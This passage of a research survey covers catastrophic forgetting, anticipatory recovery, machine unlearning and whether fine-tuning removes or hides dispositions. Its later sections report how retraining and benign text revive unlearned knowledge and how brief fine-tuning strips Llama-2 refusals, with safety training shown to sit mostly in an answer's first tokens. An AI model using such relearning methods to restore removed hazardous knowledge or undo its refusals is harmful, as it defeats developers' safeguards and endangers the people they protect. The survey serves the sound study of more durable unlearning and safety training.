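Here α is the starting strength, t is the number of training batches and β is the rate of forgetting. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, accuracy falls from 95 to 67 percent in ten batches. If β is 0.05, it falls only to 77 percent. The measured β fell as the network got more practice at a task.

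Part of the saving probably came from the network's growing skill with such pictures in general, as well as from practice on the task itself. By the time a task had returned often, the network had also learned more of the other tasks, and from the third task on, it learned each new one faster than the last. Apart from the first two tasks, it also forgot later ones more slowly after a single round of training. The first two were unusual in that learning the second badly disrupted the first, so experiments with only two tasks may make forgetting look worse than it is in longer sequences.

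*Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) tested networks on sequences of hundreds or thousands of image tasks that overlapped and recurred. Networks trained with ordinary gradient descent steadily accumulated knowledge. In this setting, recurring tasks work somewhat like replay.

Repetition doesn't always slow forgetting. In *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent alternated between two tasks. It trained on crossing a grid with obstacles until it succeeded 80 percent of the time, then on an empty grid until its success rate on the first task fell to 10 percent or less. In six training runs, the agent took longer to forget the first task as training went on. In other runs, it kept forgetting and relearning the task at fairly regular intervals.

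### Recovery before the return

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model with a billion weights, on 100 news articles. They trained it for ten steps on the opening of each article in turn, and went through the articles five times in the same order. After each article, they measured the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next word or word fragment) on all 100.

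During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until the model had reached about the sixtieth article, then began to fall. By the time the first article came round again, the model had undone more than half of the forgetting from that pass. The other articles showed the same pattern. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery.

The model never saw two articles in the same prompt, and the articles had no systematic overlap. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the articles after the first on every pass, the loss on the first article kept rising until that article came round again. The shuffled and repeated-order runs used the same articles and the same number of steps, so a general improvement at predicting news can't explain the difference. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reports recovery without any recurrence, but that effect doesn't depend on a repeated order, so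 it can't explain the difference either.

They measure the effect with a recovery score:

recovery score = (peak loss − loss just before return) / (peak loss − loss just after last training)

Suppose the loss on an article is 0.5 just after training, rises to 2.5 and falls to 1.3 before the article returns. The recovery of 1.2 is 0.6 of the 2.0 increase, so the score is 0.6. The score can't be negative, because the peak is the highest loss in the interval. Even a loss that only fluctuates gets a positive score, so comparisons between conditions are more informative than any single score.

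A fixed order also left the models better prepared for the next article. The table shows the average loss on each article just before the model trained on it, from the second pass to the fifth.

| Model size (Yang and colleagues) | Fixed order | Shuffled on each pass |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

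Shuffling also makes some articles return early and others late, but this probably doesn't explain the gap. Forgetting is usually fastest at first, so the articles that return early should gain more than the late ones lose.

### When the effect appears

Yang and colleagues varied many parts of the experiment, mostly with 25 articles:

| What they changed | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|
| Model size, from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights | Stronger in larger models, with a sharp rise between 160 and 410 million |
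| Width and depth, starting from random weights | Noticeable only with a width of at least 512 and at least 8 layers |
| Amount of pretraining | Present without any, but stronger with more |
| Steps per article, from 1 to 20 | Generally stronger with more steps |
| Optimizer | Stronger with Adam than with plain gradient descent |
| Length of each extract | Weaker for longer extracts, unless the model takes more steps |
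| Freezing the first layers | Weaker with more frozen layers |
| Number of articles, from 10 to 200 | Clear in every case |

A single step per article produced no recovery at the usual learning rate and only slight recovery at ten times that rate. Splitting the same total update into more, smaller steps increased the recovery.

Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, but these were reset for every article, so the recovery must come from the weights. Zhou also reset them before relearning.

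Most of the changes that strengthened recovery also help a model fit each article before moving on, so the effect of size may have a simpler explanation. The smallest model may have shown little recovery because ten steps weren't enough for it to learn an article well. If so, it might recover more with more steps or a better learning rate.

They also found anticipatory recovery in GPT-2 and several image networks, though it was strongest in language models. But they tried each of the changes above in only one setting, and their largest model is tiny by current standards. No one seems to have independently replicated or directly challenged the findings yet.

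### How neighbouring articles come to help each other

One possibility is that the model learns which article comes next. Yang and colleagues took a model that had been through the sequence four times, trained copies of it on one article each, and measured how the loss on every other article changed.

Training on an article lowered the loss on those near it in the sequence, and it helped the articles before it nearly as much as those after it. This seems to happen because a fixed order makes neighbouring articles use the weights in more similar ways, so a step that helps one also helps the other. If the model had learned to predict the next article, training should mainly have helped later articles. The effect resembles the gains from partial relearning in Hinton and Plaut's network, except that here the training order determines which items help each other.

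The benefit also depended on where in the cycle training stopped. In longer sequences, there was little or no benefit for about 10 to 15 articles at either end. The model had only just trained on the articles at the end, so it had forgotten little of them. The articles at the start were about to return, so it may already have recovered most of what it could.

Yang and colleagues also tracked the weights of the last layer. Plotted along the three directions in which they varied most, the weights followed a helix that made one turn per pass and gradually converged. Shortly before an article returned, the weights approached where they had been when the model last trained on it. They argue that cyclic training needn't produce this shape and that the shape seems essential for anticipatory recovery.

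The helix is weaker evidence than it looks that neighbouring articles have become more alike, because a loop would appear even if they had nothing in common. Suppose each article pushes the weights in its own unrelated direction, and the weights roughly return to where they started after each pass. Weights half a pass apart then differ by the effects of many articles, while weights one article apart differ by the effect of only one. The largest variation in the weights therefore takes a whole pass to complete, and a plot of the main directions will show a loop with one turn per pass. The measurements of how training on one article changes the loss on another are better evidence that neighbours have become more alike.

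### A model with a slow part and a fast part

A much smaller model shows how a fixed order could have this effect. It represents each article i by a random list of numbers xᵢ. A table of weights P, which changes slowly, turns this list into an embedding zᵢ = Pxᵢ. A second set of weights, w, adapts quickly. In the simplest version, the loss on an article is half the squared distance between its embedding and w:

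loss = ½‖Pxᵢ − w‖²

Training on an article has two steps:

1. The model changes P slightly, which moves zᵢ a little towards w.
2. It then sets w equal to zᵢ, which brings the loss on this article to zero.

When the next article arrives, w is still where it was at the end of the previous one. Step 1 therefore pulls each embedding towards the embedding of the article before it. For example, if the previous embedding is at 0 and the new one is at 10, a slow step that covers a tenth of the distance moves the new one to 9.

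Over many passes, sharp differences between neighbours fade first. Differences that build up gradually over the whole sequence last longest, so the embeddings form a ring in the order of training. In this version, the embeddings would eventually converge to a single point. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that gives each article its own random target, and again a ring formed.

On a ring of radius 1, the loss on the first article is 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle w has moved round the ring since training on that article. The loss is 1 after a quarter of the ring, 2 at the halfway point and 1 again at three-quarters. When w is 30 degrees short of a full turn, the loss has fallen to 0.13. By then the model has recovered most of what it forgot, although it hasn't trained on the first article again and doesn't represent which article comes next.

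The small model doesn't explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in other networks. Its recovery also keeps growing over many passes, whereas recovery in the language models was already strongest after two or three. And it assumes that weights are cleanly divided into slow and fast ones, a division nobody has identified in a language model. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models can better develop weights that adapt quickly to each article, and that they have more capacity to bring the representations of neighbouring articles together.

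### How much of the order has to be fixed?

In one experiment with 25 articles, Yang and colleagues shuffled the second through the twenty-fourth on every pass, so the only constant in the order was that the twenty-fifth article came immediately before the first. The loss on the first article still fell somewhat before that article returned.

In another experiment, they kept 20 articles in a fixed order and followed each pass through them with 20 to 100 new articles that never appeared again. The model still showed anticipatory recovery on the second through twentieth articles. Because the gap kept changing, the model can't have been relying on the number of steps since it last saw an article.

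The slow-and-fast model predicts both results, because the pull acts between one article and the next. Recovery therefore seems to need only the same article coming just before, though it is probably stronger when several of the preceding articles stay the same. The articles also don't have to be identical each time. Masking up to 30 percent of the text or shifting the extract by up to 128 words and word fragments weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

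By contrast, the slower forgetting in Davidson and Mozer's experiment needed no fixed cycle, since they mixed examples of all the old tasks together.

### Does repetition alone predict the dip?

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out mathematically what repetition does in a linear network. They assume that some set of weights w* solves every task, and that the network trains on each task until it gets everything right. As in Stone and Jupp's proof, training then removes only the part of the remaining error in the weights that lies along the current task's inputs:

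wₜ − w* = P(wₜ₋₁ − w*)

Here P is the projection that does this, not the table of the previous model. A projection can't make a vector longer, so the weights never move further from w*. The network can still get worse at an earlier task in the meantime.

When the network alternates between two tasks, its average error on them depends on the angle θ between their inputs. If there is only one such angle, the error after k rounds of training, ending with the second task, is at most

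½(cos²θ)^(k−1) sin²θ

| Angle between the tasks | Largest error after one cycle | Largest error after ten cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0000005 |

Similar tasks disturb each other less at first, but repetition repairs the damage much more slowly because each round changes the weights so little.

Evron and colleagues show that forgetting can be almost total when there are many tasks and none is repeated. If the same T tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, forgetting must shrink towards zero, however the tasks are related. But their guarantee applies only after more than T cycles, which means over 100 cycles for 100 tasks. Yang and colleagues' model went through its articles only five times.

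*Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) proves similar guarantees for networks that classify inputs, if one averages the weights over all of training. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the average forgetting over a cycle. The lower bound can be negative when examples from different tasks overlap in a helpful way, so training on some tasks may improve others. These results concern averages and don't show whether the loss on a task should peak and then fall before the task returns.

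We can use the projection rule to check this in a network with two weights. The weights that solve each task form a line through w*. Suppose the network has just learned task 1 and is at distance 1 from w*. The table gives its squared distance from the line for task 1 as it learns the other tasks in turn.

| Angles of the tasks' lines | Error on task 1 after each later task |
|---|---|
| 0°, 30°, 60° | 0.19, 0.42 |
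| 0°, 30°, 60°, 90°, 120°, 150° | 0.19, 0.42, 0.42, 0.24, 0.06 |

In the top row, the error rises without a dip until task 1 returns. The same happens in the next cycle, but the error reaches only 0.06, so forgetting shrinks with repetition.

The bottom row does have a dip, because a line at 150° is only 30° away from the line at 0°. The last tasks resembled the first from the start, so the dip appears in the first cycle, before any task has been repeated. The news articles were in random order and had no such arrangement. Training can't create one in a linear network, because the overlap between two tasks' inputs never changes. The theory therefore explains why forgetting shrinks over repeated cycles but gives no reason to expect a dip when the tasks are unrelated. The slow-and-fast model can produce a dip because training changes its embeddings.

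The two lines of work also got opposite results for a fixed order, but they used different tasks and measures. In a demonstration with 128 tasks, Evron and colleagues found that a random order led to less forgetting than a fixed cycle. They chose tasks on which a cycle does badly, and averaged the error over all the tasks the network had seen. Yang and colleagues found that their models did better with a fixed order, but they measured the loss only on the next article. A model could be well prepared for that article and still do worse on the rest.

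Repeating the tasks can't remove forgetting if no set of weights solves them all. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, Ibrahim (2026) trained simulated electrical circuits to turn one input into 1 and another into 0, and then to do the reverse. A circuit can't do both at once, however often the tasks alternate. In a typical run, training on the second task raised the error on the first from 0.081 to 0.494.

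Even when the tasks are compatible, the way a network represents them matters. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) took networks that each draw a picture, such as a skull, and repeatedly fine-tuned them on a cycle of variations of that picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and others were trained by gradient descent. When the variations suited the Picbreeder networks' internal structure, those networks returned to a close likeness of the original picture, while the networks trained by gradient descent drew visibly degraded versions. When the variations didn't suit that structure, all the networks forgot a great deal.

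### Memories written by cycling the weights

Cycles can also leave a record in the weights when there is no second task. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2026), in *Cyclic perturbations encode memories in trained neural networks without loss of performance*, used 41 small networks that had learned to tell handwritten 2s from 6s with almost no training error. They stored a number, such as 0.001, as follows:

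1. They added 0.000025 to every weight, then ran 2,000 steps of gradient descent on the digits to repair any damage.
2. They repeated this until the additions came to 0.001, then reversed the process by subtracting the same amounts.
3. They ran this whole cycle up to 200 times.

At first, the weights didn't return to their starting values after a cycle, because the additions took the network into regions where its error rose and gradient descent moved the weights elsewhere. After many cycles, the network settled where the whole path up and down was free of error, and the weights then returned to their starting values.

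To read the stored number, they put copies of the network through one cycle each, varying the cycle's size. For cycles up to 0.001, the weights returned to where they started. As the size increased beyond that, more and more of the weights ended up elsewhere, so the size at which this began gave the stored number. The networks' error on new digits didn't noticeably change.

They could also store two numbers, 0.001 and 0.0005, but the smaller one disappeared after about 140 cycles. It lasted for at least 360 cycles when they added a kind of noise that kept pushing the network towards the edge of the error-free region. Ordinary random noise in the weights didn't help, and in large amounts it erased the memory.

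These networks store the size of a disturbance, which is very different from a fact or a skill, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much forgotten knowledge survives fine-tuning. But it is another example of a record of past training that appears only when someone disturbs the weights in the right way.

The idea came from physics, where repeatedly deforming some disordered materials leaves a similar record. In *Learning by training*, Zu and Goodrich (2026) found a closer parallel to relearning in a simulated packing of 128 soft particles. They adjusted the particles' sizes by gradient descent to give the packing a target Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material narrows when stretched. They then moved the target back and forth between 0.5 and 0.

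After 23 cycles, one representative packing took one to two orders of magnitude fewer steps to reach a target within this range than it did at first. The number of steps jumped more than tenfold once the target lay outside the range, so cycling hadn't simply made the packing easier to adjust in general.

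## Does machine unlearning delete knowledge or hide it?

In the experiments so far, networks forgot as a side effect of learning something else. In machine unlearning, developers try to make a model forget on purpose, for example to remove someone's private data, a copyrighted book or knowledge that could help people do serious harm. The forget set is the material they want to remove, and the retain set is the material they want to keep.

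The standard of success is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the goal as

U(M, forget set) ≈ A(retain set)

where M is the trained model, U the unlearning method and A the original training procedure. Researchers rarely have a retrained model to compare with, because the point of unlearning is to avoid the cost of retraining. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million.

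Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define deletion without a retrained model. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the model would have learned that instead, and its weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has deleted the date only if this difference has gone too, so that nobody could work out the year from the weights. In symbols,

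I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the trained weights, Y is the answer, and I is the mutual information, which measures how many bits one carries about the other. The definition only applies to facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data.

### How developers make a model forget

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the error on the forget set. This soon damages other abilities, so developers usually also keep the error on the retain set low by minimising −L_forget + L_retain. Other methods train the model to answer with a refusal such as "I don't know". Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations in chosen layers towards a random vector for text from the forget set, while keeping those for other text close to their old values. *K-Bench* (2026) also describes methods that intervene only while the model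 is running, which can't delete anything from the weights because they leave them unchanged.

A model retrained without the forget set can still assign fairly high probability to some of it, so unlearning should not aim to raise the error on that set as far as possible. Lu and colleagues give the example of an invented novelist whose father was a radiologist. They asked three models which of his books most clearly shows the influence of his father's profession. The original model named the right book, while a model retrained without the data about him made up a plausible title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*. The third model, which had collapsed, repeated the word "keen". If the aim is to avoid answers to which the original model assigns high probability, this repetition scores better than the retrained model's answer. Refusals have a different drawback, because they can reveal whose data the developer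 removed.

### The same outputs from different weights

A model may still hold knowledge even if it behaves exactly like one trained without it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed this with models of 100 million weights, which take little compute to retrain. The original model learned from a billion tokens (words and word fragments) of English and a billion of Korean. A second model, the "oracle", learned only from the English.

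Lee and colleagues then trained two more models to reproduce the oracle's outputs on both languages. One started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the oracle almost perfectly, so judging by their outputs, none of the three had learned Korean.

They then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The model that had started from the original weights learned Korean much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The same happened when they removed multiplication and division from a model and kept addition and subtraction.

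The hundred-question network showed that, in principle, networks with identical outputs can store different amounts of knowledge, and the same thing happened here in trained language models. The model that started from random weights is a good control because both models had the same training to imitate the oracle, so that training can't explain why only one of them relearned quickly. But the advantage could come from anything useful for Korean, such as its grammar or common words, so the experiment doesn't show that particular facts survived.

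### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger used the method of the birthday test to test facts directly. They made a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. One set paired twentieth-century events with their years. They used plain text for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the test.

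They measured the result with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method tested: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. Unlearning more aggressively made little difference. In one test on the years, RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25 percent, but retraining still brought back most of the facts.

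Most of the knowledge had clearly survived, but the recovery rate somewhat overstates how much because it counts correct guesses. Suppose the original model answers 70 percent of the four-option questions correctly. A recovery rate of 88 percent then means an accuracy of about 62 percent. Guessing alone would give 25 percent, so the model has recovered about 37 of the original 45 points above chance, or 81 percent. A model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 36 percent.

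The result was different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of invented people and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high with RMU, but below 35 percent with the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birth years scored at most 31.2 percent after the same retraining. If the original model got nearly all the questions right, a recovery rate below 35 percent means that models unlearned with those two methods did hardly better than the one that had never learned the birth years.

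They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, as Jain and colleagues found in small networks. Many unlearning experiments first fine-tune a model on invented facts, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. But this comparison used only one set of fine-tuned facts.

They also checked whether their test could find knowledge they knew was still in a model. They taught the model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held everything it had learned. After unlearning, the model got 35 percent of the unlearned birth years right, compared with 82 percent of the others. Retraining it on some of the unlearned birth years raised its accuracy on the rest of them to 83 percent.

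The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hides each fact in a separate place, retraining on some of the facts may not recover the others. The test also works only for independent facts, not for skills such as programming.

### Recovery from harmless text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that text only loosely related to the forget set can also restore unlearned knowledge. They trained a model on passages from the Harry Potter books, among other material, and made it unlearn them. They then retrained it on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger. Before this retraining, the unlearned model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. Afterwards, it answered "Hermione Granger".

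Another experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. After a model had unlearned ten of the authors, retraining on questions about some of their books brought back the titles of others. In both experiments, the missing names returned more than 70 percent of the time if the unlearning had been light, and less often if it had gone further. With TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 steps of retraining.

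In another experiment, a model memorised lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was sometimes followed by "Mark". Hu and colleagues made it unlearn the lists until it never produced "Anthony Mark", then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often it produced the pair after retraining.

| Retraining steps | Pair had appeared once in the original lists | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
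|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

"Mark" never appeared in the retraining text, so the link between the names must have survived in the weights. The zeros for a pair that had appeared only once also help rule out the idea that retraining makes "Mark" a likely guess after "Anthony" in any model. Hu and colleagues explain that unlearning makes each name less likely but doesn't remove the association between them, so "Mark" becomes likely again once "Anthony" does.

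### When does unlearning become irreversible?

Xu and colleagues classify unlearning by whether relearning can reverse it and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that it also damages knowledge the model should keep. They consider unlearning ideal when it is irreversible but not catastrophic.

Forgetting was usually reversible after a single unlearning request. One version of gradient ascent lowered the forget-set accuracy of Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, from 78.9 percent to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on the learning rate. One training pass through the forget set brought it back to about 77 percent. The unlearning also wasn't well targeted, since accuracy on the retain set fell by nearly as many points.

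They also compared the model's activations before and after unlearning, measuring how well their main directions lined up and how far their average had moved. When relearning worked after a single unlearning request, the activations were still largely intact. Small changes near the output can ruin a model's scores while leaving most of its internal features unchanged.

When models had to forget up to 100 things in succession, some models' performance collapsed on everything. Relearning restored some of these models completely but not others, depending on the method, the learning rate and the number of requests. Changing the prompts, adding worked examples and rounding the weights had all failed to restore the models that later recovered through relearning, so when these weaker tests fail to recover knowledge, that isn't good evidence that it was deleted.

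However, relearning the forget set teaches the answers again, so Xu and colleagues' definition could count even perfect deletion as reversible. And if a model can't relearn the material at all, it may have lost its ability to learn rather than just the knowledge. Telling these cases apart would require comparing its relearning with that of a model trained without the forget set. Xu and colleagues also tried relearning from other data, which worked more slowly. They report one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, but say such cases are exceptionally hard to achieve.

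### Is it the topic or the form of the text?

Harmless text may revive forgotten knowledge because it shares a topic with the forget set. Hu and colleagues found that their model produced the forgotten name "Anthony Mark" 20 percent of the time after retraining on English women's names, but only 9 percent after retraining on gibberish. In BLUR, a later benchmark that sorts retraining texts by their relevance to the forgotten topic, more relevant texts revived more knowledge.

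Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the text matters more than its relevance. They point out that BLUR trained for a fixed number of passes through each text, so longer texts got more training steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and compared the best results, the advantage of relevant texts largely disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even "lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as descriptions of Harry.

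The filler results also fit their explanation awkwardly. They scored similarity of form from 0 to 1, based on how many letters must change to turn one sentence into another. The filler scored 0.18 against the Harry Potter questions, and the descriptions scored 0.19. The closeness of these scores might explain the similar results, but both scores are very low. A simpler explanation is that the unlearning was so fragile that almost any further training disrupted it.

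Their main experiment is stronger. They made a model unlearn ten of the TOFU authors and tested whether it could give an author's full name from a place and date of birth, such as Kuwait City and 8 September 1956. They retrained it in one of two ways:

- **Same authors:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- **Same form:** requests for the full names of different authors, whom the model hadn't unlearned.

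The questions in the same form restored more names than the questions about the same authors with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions in the same form restored names quickly, while those about the same authors restored none.

This result is striking because the questions about the same authors contained the missing names. One answer stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Training on the name and birthplace together didn't help the model produce the name when given the birthplace, but training it to do this for other authors did.

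Yoon and colleagues suggest that this is because the answers all began with nearly the same words, "The full name of the author…". During unlearning, the error rose more on this standard phrase than on the names themselves. Retraining with the same phrase lowered the error on it, and the model could give the names again. This resembles the loss of task alignment that Zheng and colleagues described.

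But the questions in the same form also gave the model practice at the same task, so it's unclear whether the wording or the task mattered. Asking for other authors' names in very different words could separate the two. An experiment by Hu and colleagues gives some evidence that shared words aren't enough. English text ending in "Anthony" revived the pair every time, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" revived it only 9 percent of the time, the same rate as gibberish.

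Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested which words in a question a model relies on by removing one word at a time and measuring how much less likely the model's answer became. On questions about news articles, the unlearned model relied on much the same words as before unlearning in 70 percent of cases where it still answered correctly, and in only 35 percent of cases where it answered wrongly. A different answer would naturally depend on different words, so this doesn't show that relying on different words caused the forgetting. But changing the prompt alone brought back some of the answers, so the model must still have contained those.

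### Damage that relearning easily repairs

A third explanation is that unlearning mainly changes a model's representations along directions where relearning can reverse most of the change. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 on a forget set and found that a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along these directions. Relearning often reversed over 90 percent of this change, but much less of the change along minor directions.

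They explain this with a simplified, linear model of training. If σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, then relearning for T steps reverses a share of roughly

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

of the change in that direction, where c is a constant. Suppose cσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, so relearning reverses 95 percent of the change. For a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance, cσ²T is 0.03, and relearning reverses only 3 percent. It would take 100 times as many steps to reverse 95 percent there. The model assumes that the relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set, which is more plausible for similar questions than for gibberish.

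Xiao and colleagues tested whether avoiding the dominant directions makes unlearning last longer. They removed 32 directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning error, so that unlearning acted mainly on what was left. In a test of cybersecurity knowledge, they retrained the model on four-fifths of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was 31.6 percent when they had removed the dominant directions, 36.9 percent for directions from the middle of the ranking and 37.6 percent for random ones. Removing other directions therefore worked less well, although the difference of 5 or 6 points is modest.

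They also report a much larger difference in how much accuracy rose during retraining: 5.7 points with the dominant directions removed, and over 17 points with the others removed. More than half of this difference is because the other two models started below 20 percent, which is worse than guessing among four options, so accuracy after retraining is the fairer comparison.

These findings fit *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, where damage shared by many facts was easy to undo, unlike damage specific to each fact. They may also be compatible with Yoon and colleagues' explanation. Many facts share a standard way of phrasing answers, so that phrasing could well lie along the dominant directions. Measuring how much retraining with the same phrase restores those directions would help test this.

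### Methods that last longer

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model that started from random weights imitated the oracle without picking up any hidden knowledge of Korean. This suggests a practical method that doesn't need an oracle. A developer first makes a model unlearn something, then distills it by training a new model from random weights to reproduce the first model's outputs. The new model should learn only what those outputs reveal.

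In tests with up to 500 steps of relearning, distilled models regained the removed abilities much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. Some were nearly as slow as a model trained without the forget set. Distillation worked less well when the unlearning before it had gone badly. In the arithmetic experiment, for example, the model that RMU produced still solved 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems and only 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems. With a better unlearning method, the figures were 1.3 and 80 percent.

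Distilling into a completely new model costs about as much as training one. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried resetting the unlearned model only partly before distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random weights

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.5 and a random weight of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. A larger α removes the knowledge more thoroughly, but repairing the model then takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 percent as much computation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be $60–80 million if the costs scale in the same way.

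In this example, the reset mostly shrinks the weights, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking without random noise can also work. Shrinking alone destroyed no information in Stone and Jupp's linear network, so the knowledge probably disappears during the distillation that follows, when the damaged network regains its abilities by training on outputs that no longer contain that knowledge.

A developer can also filter out the unwanted material before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents such filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into models with public weights. Lee and colleagues use a filtered model as their gold standard, and it learned the material slowly throughout the 500 steps. But a filtered model can still learn the material if someone trains it on that material. Filtering also requires finding the unwanted material in the whole pretraining dataset, whereas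 distillation needed labels for only about 0.01 percent of it. If a removal request arrives after training, the developer has to retrain the model for filtering to work.

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy that takes much less computation: reword the forget set in many different ways before unlearning. This should keep the model from just suppressing one standard phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded questions, retraining on other authors in the original form revived none of the forgotten names. The model also kept more of what it knew about the retained authors, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16. But the retraining questions now resembled the forget set less. Retraining on other authors with equally varied wording would be a harder test. So would unlearning facts from pretraining, since the model had learned about these authors in fine-tuning.

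Xiao and colleagues did test facts from pretraining, including Deeb and Roger's historical events. Their best method builds on one that pushes the outputs of some model components to be at right angles to their original outputs. It also removes dominant directions from the gradients, an earlier technique, and from the activations, which is their own addition. The table shows accuracy on the years of events before and after retraining on four-fifths of the events.

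| Method (Xiao and colleagues) | General knowledge | Years, after unlearning | Years, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 68.4% | – |
| RMU | 56.8% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| Right-angle method | 60.8% | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| With activations filtered | 61.5% | 29.0% | 49.5% |
| With gradients filtered | 64.6% | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| With both filtered | 63.8% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

With both filters, the model recovered about 14 percent of the original accuracy above chance, compared with about 91 percent for RMU, and lost only 1.3 points of general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from filtering the gradients. Filtering the activations helped little by itself but considerably when combined with gradient filtering.

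This is the best result so far for a method that needs little compute, but it's weaker evidence of deletion than it looks. Retraining on some facts reveals others only if the unlearning hid them in a shared way, and Xiao and colleagues designed their method to avoid the directions that facts share. The method may have deleted the years left out of retraining, or it may have hidden each one separately, a case Deeb and Roger warned their test could miss. One way to find out would be to train the model on those years too and see whether it learns them faster than equally obscure years it never knew.

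## Does fine-tuning remove a disposition or cover it?

Developers also fine-tune models to change how they behave, for example to make them refuse dangerous requests or stop producing insults. A disposition is something a model tends to do, whereas a capability is something it can do given a suitable prompt. A model that swears only when asked has the capability to swear but not the disposition.

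The return of a disposition is harder to interpret than the return of facts. Retraining a model on some people's birthdays can't teach it other people's, so if those return too, it suggests they were still stored. But a disposition can be as simple as one rule, such as "refuse harmful requests". A model that already recognises harmful requests and can write a refusal might learn this rule from a few examples, whether or not it ever followed it before. Refusals on held-out requests don't show that the disposition was still stored, because a newly learned rule would cover those requests too.

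### Refusals that vanish and return

Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, refused all the harmful requests in a standard test before brief fine-tuning and none afterward. They then trained it for ten passes on ten harmful requests paired with refusals the model had written before the fine-tuning. Its refusal rate rose to about 99 percent.

They find it implausible that so little fine-tuning could erase safety training, which typically uses over 100,000 examples. But developers may need that many examples to teach a model to handle difficult cases well, while the basic tendency to refuse takes far fewer. The test also doesn't show whether the model regained its old judgement, since a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100 percent.

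### Safety training in the first few words

Refusals may be easy to remove and restore because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared pretrained and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and found that safety training had mainly changed the models' predictions for the first few tokens of an answer.

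Suppose a pretrained model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 5 percent of the time, and always continues as it began. If safety training raises this to 99 percent and changes nothing else, the model will almost always refuse. But its continuations after other openings are unchanged, so later training can restore the harmful answers by changing only the opening, which works like the weight g in the hundred-question network. Qi and colleagues therefore propose a fine-tuning method that protects a model's predictions for the first tokens.

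Safety training can go deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how strongly training models in stages suppressed unsafe text at each position in an answer. The average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training.

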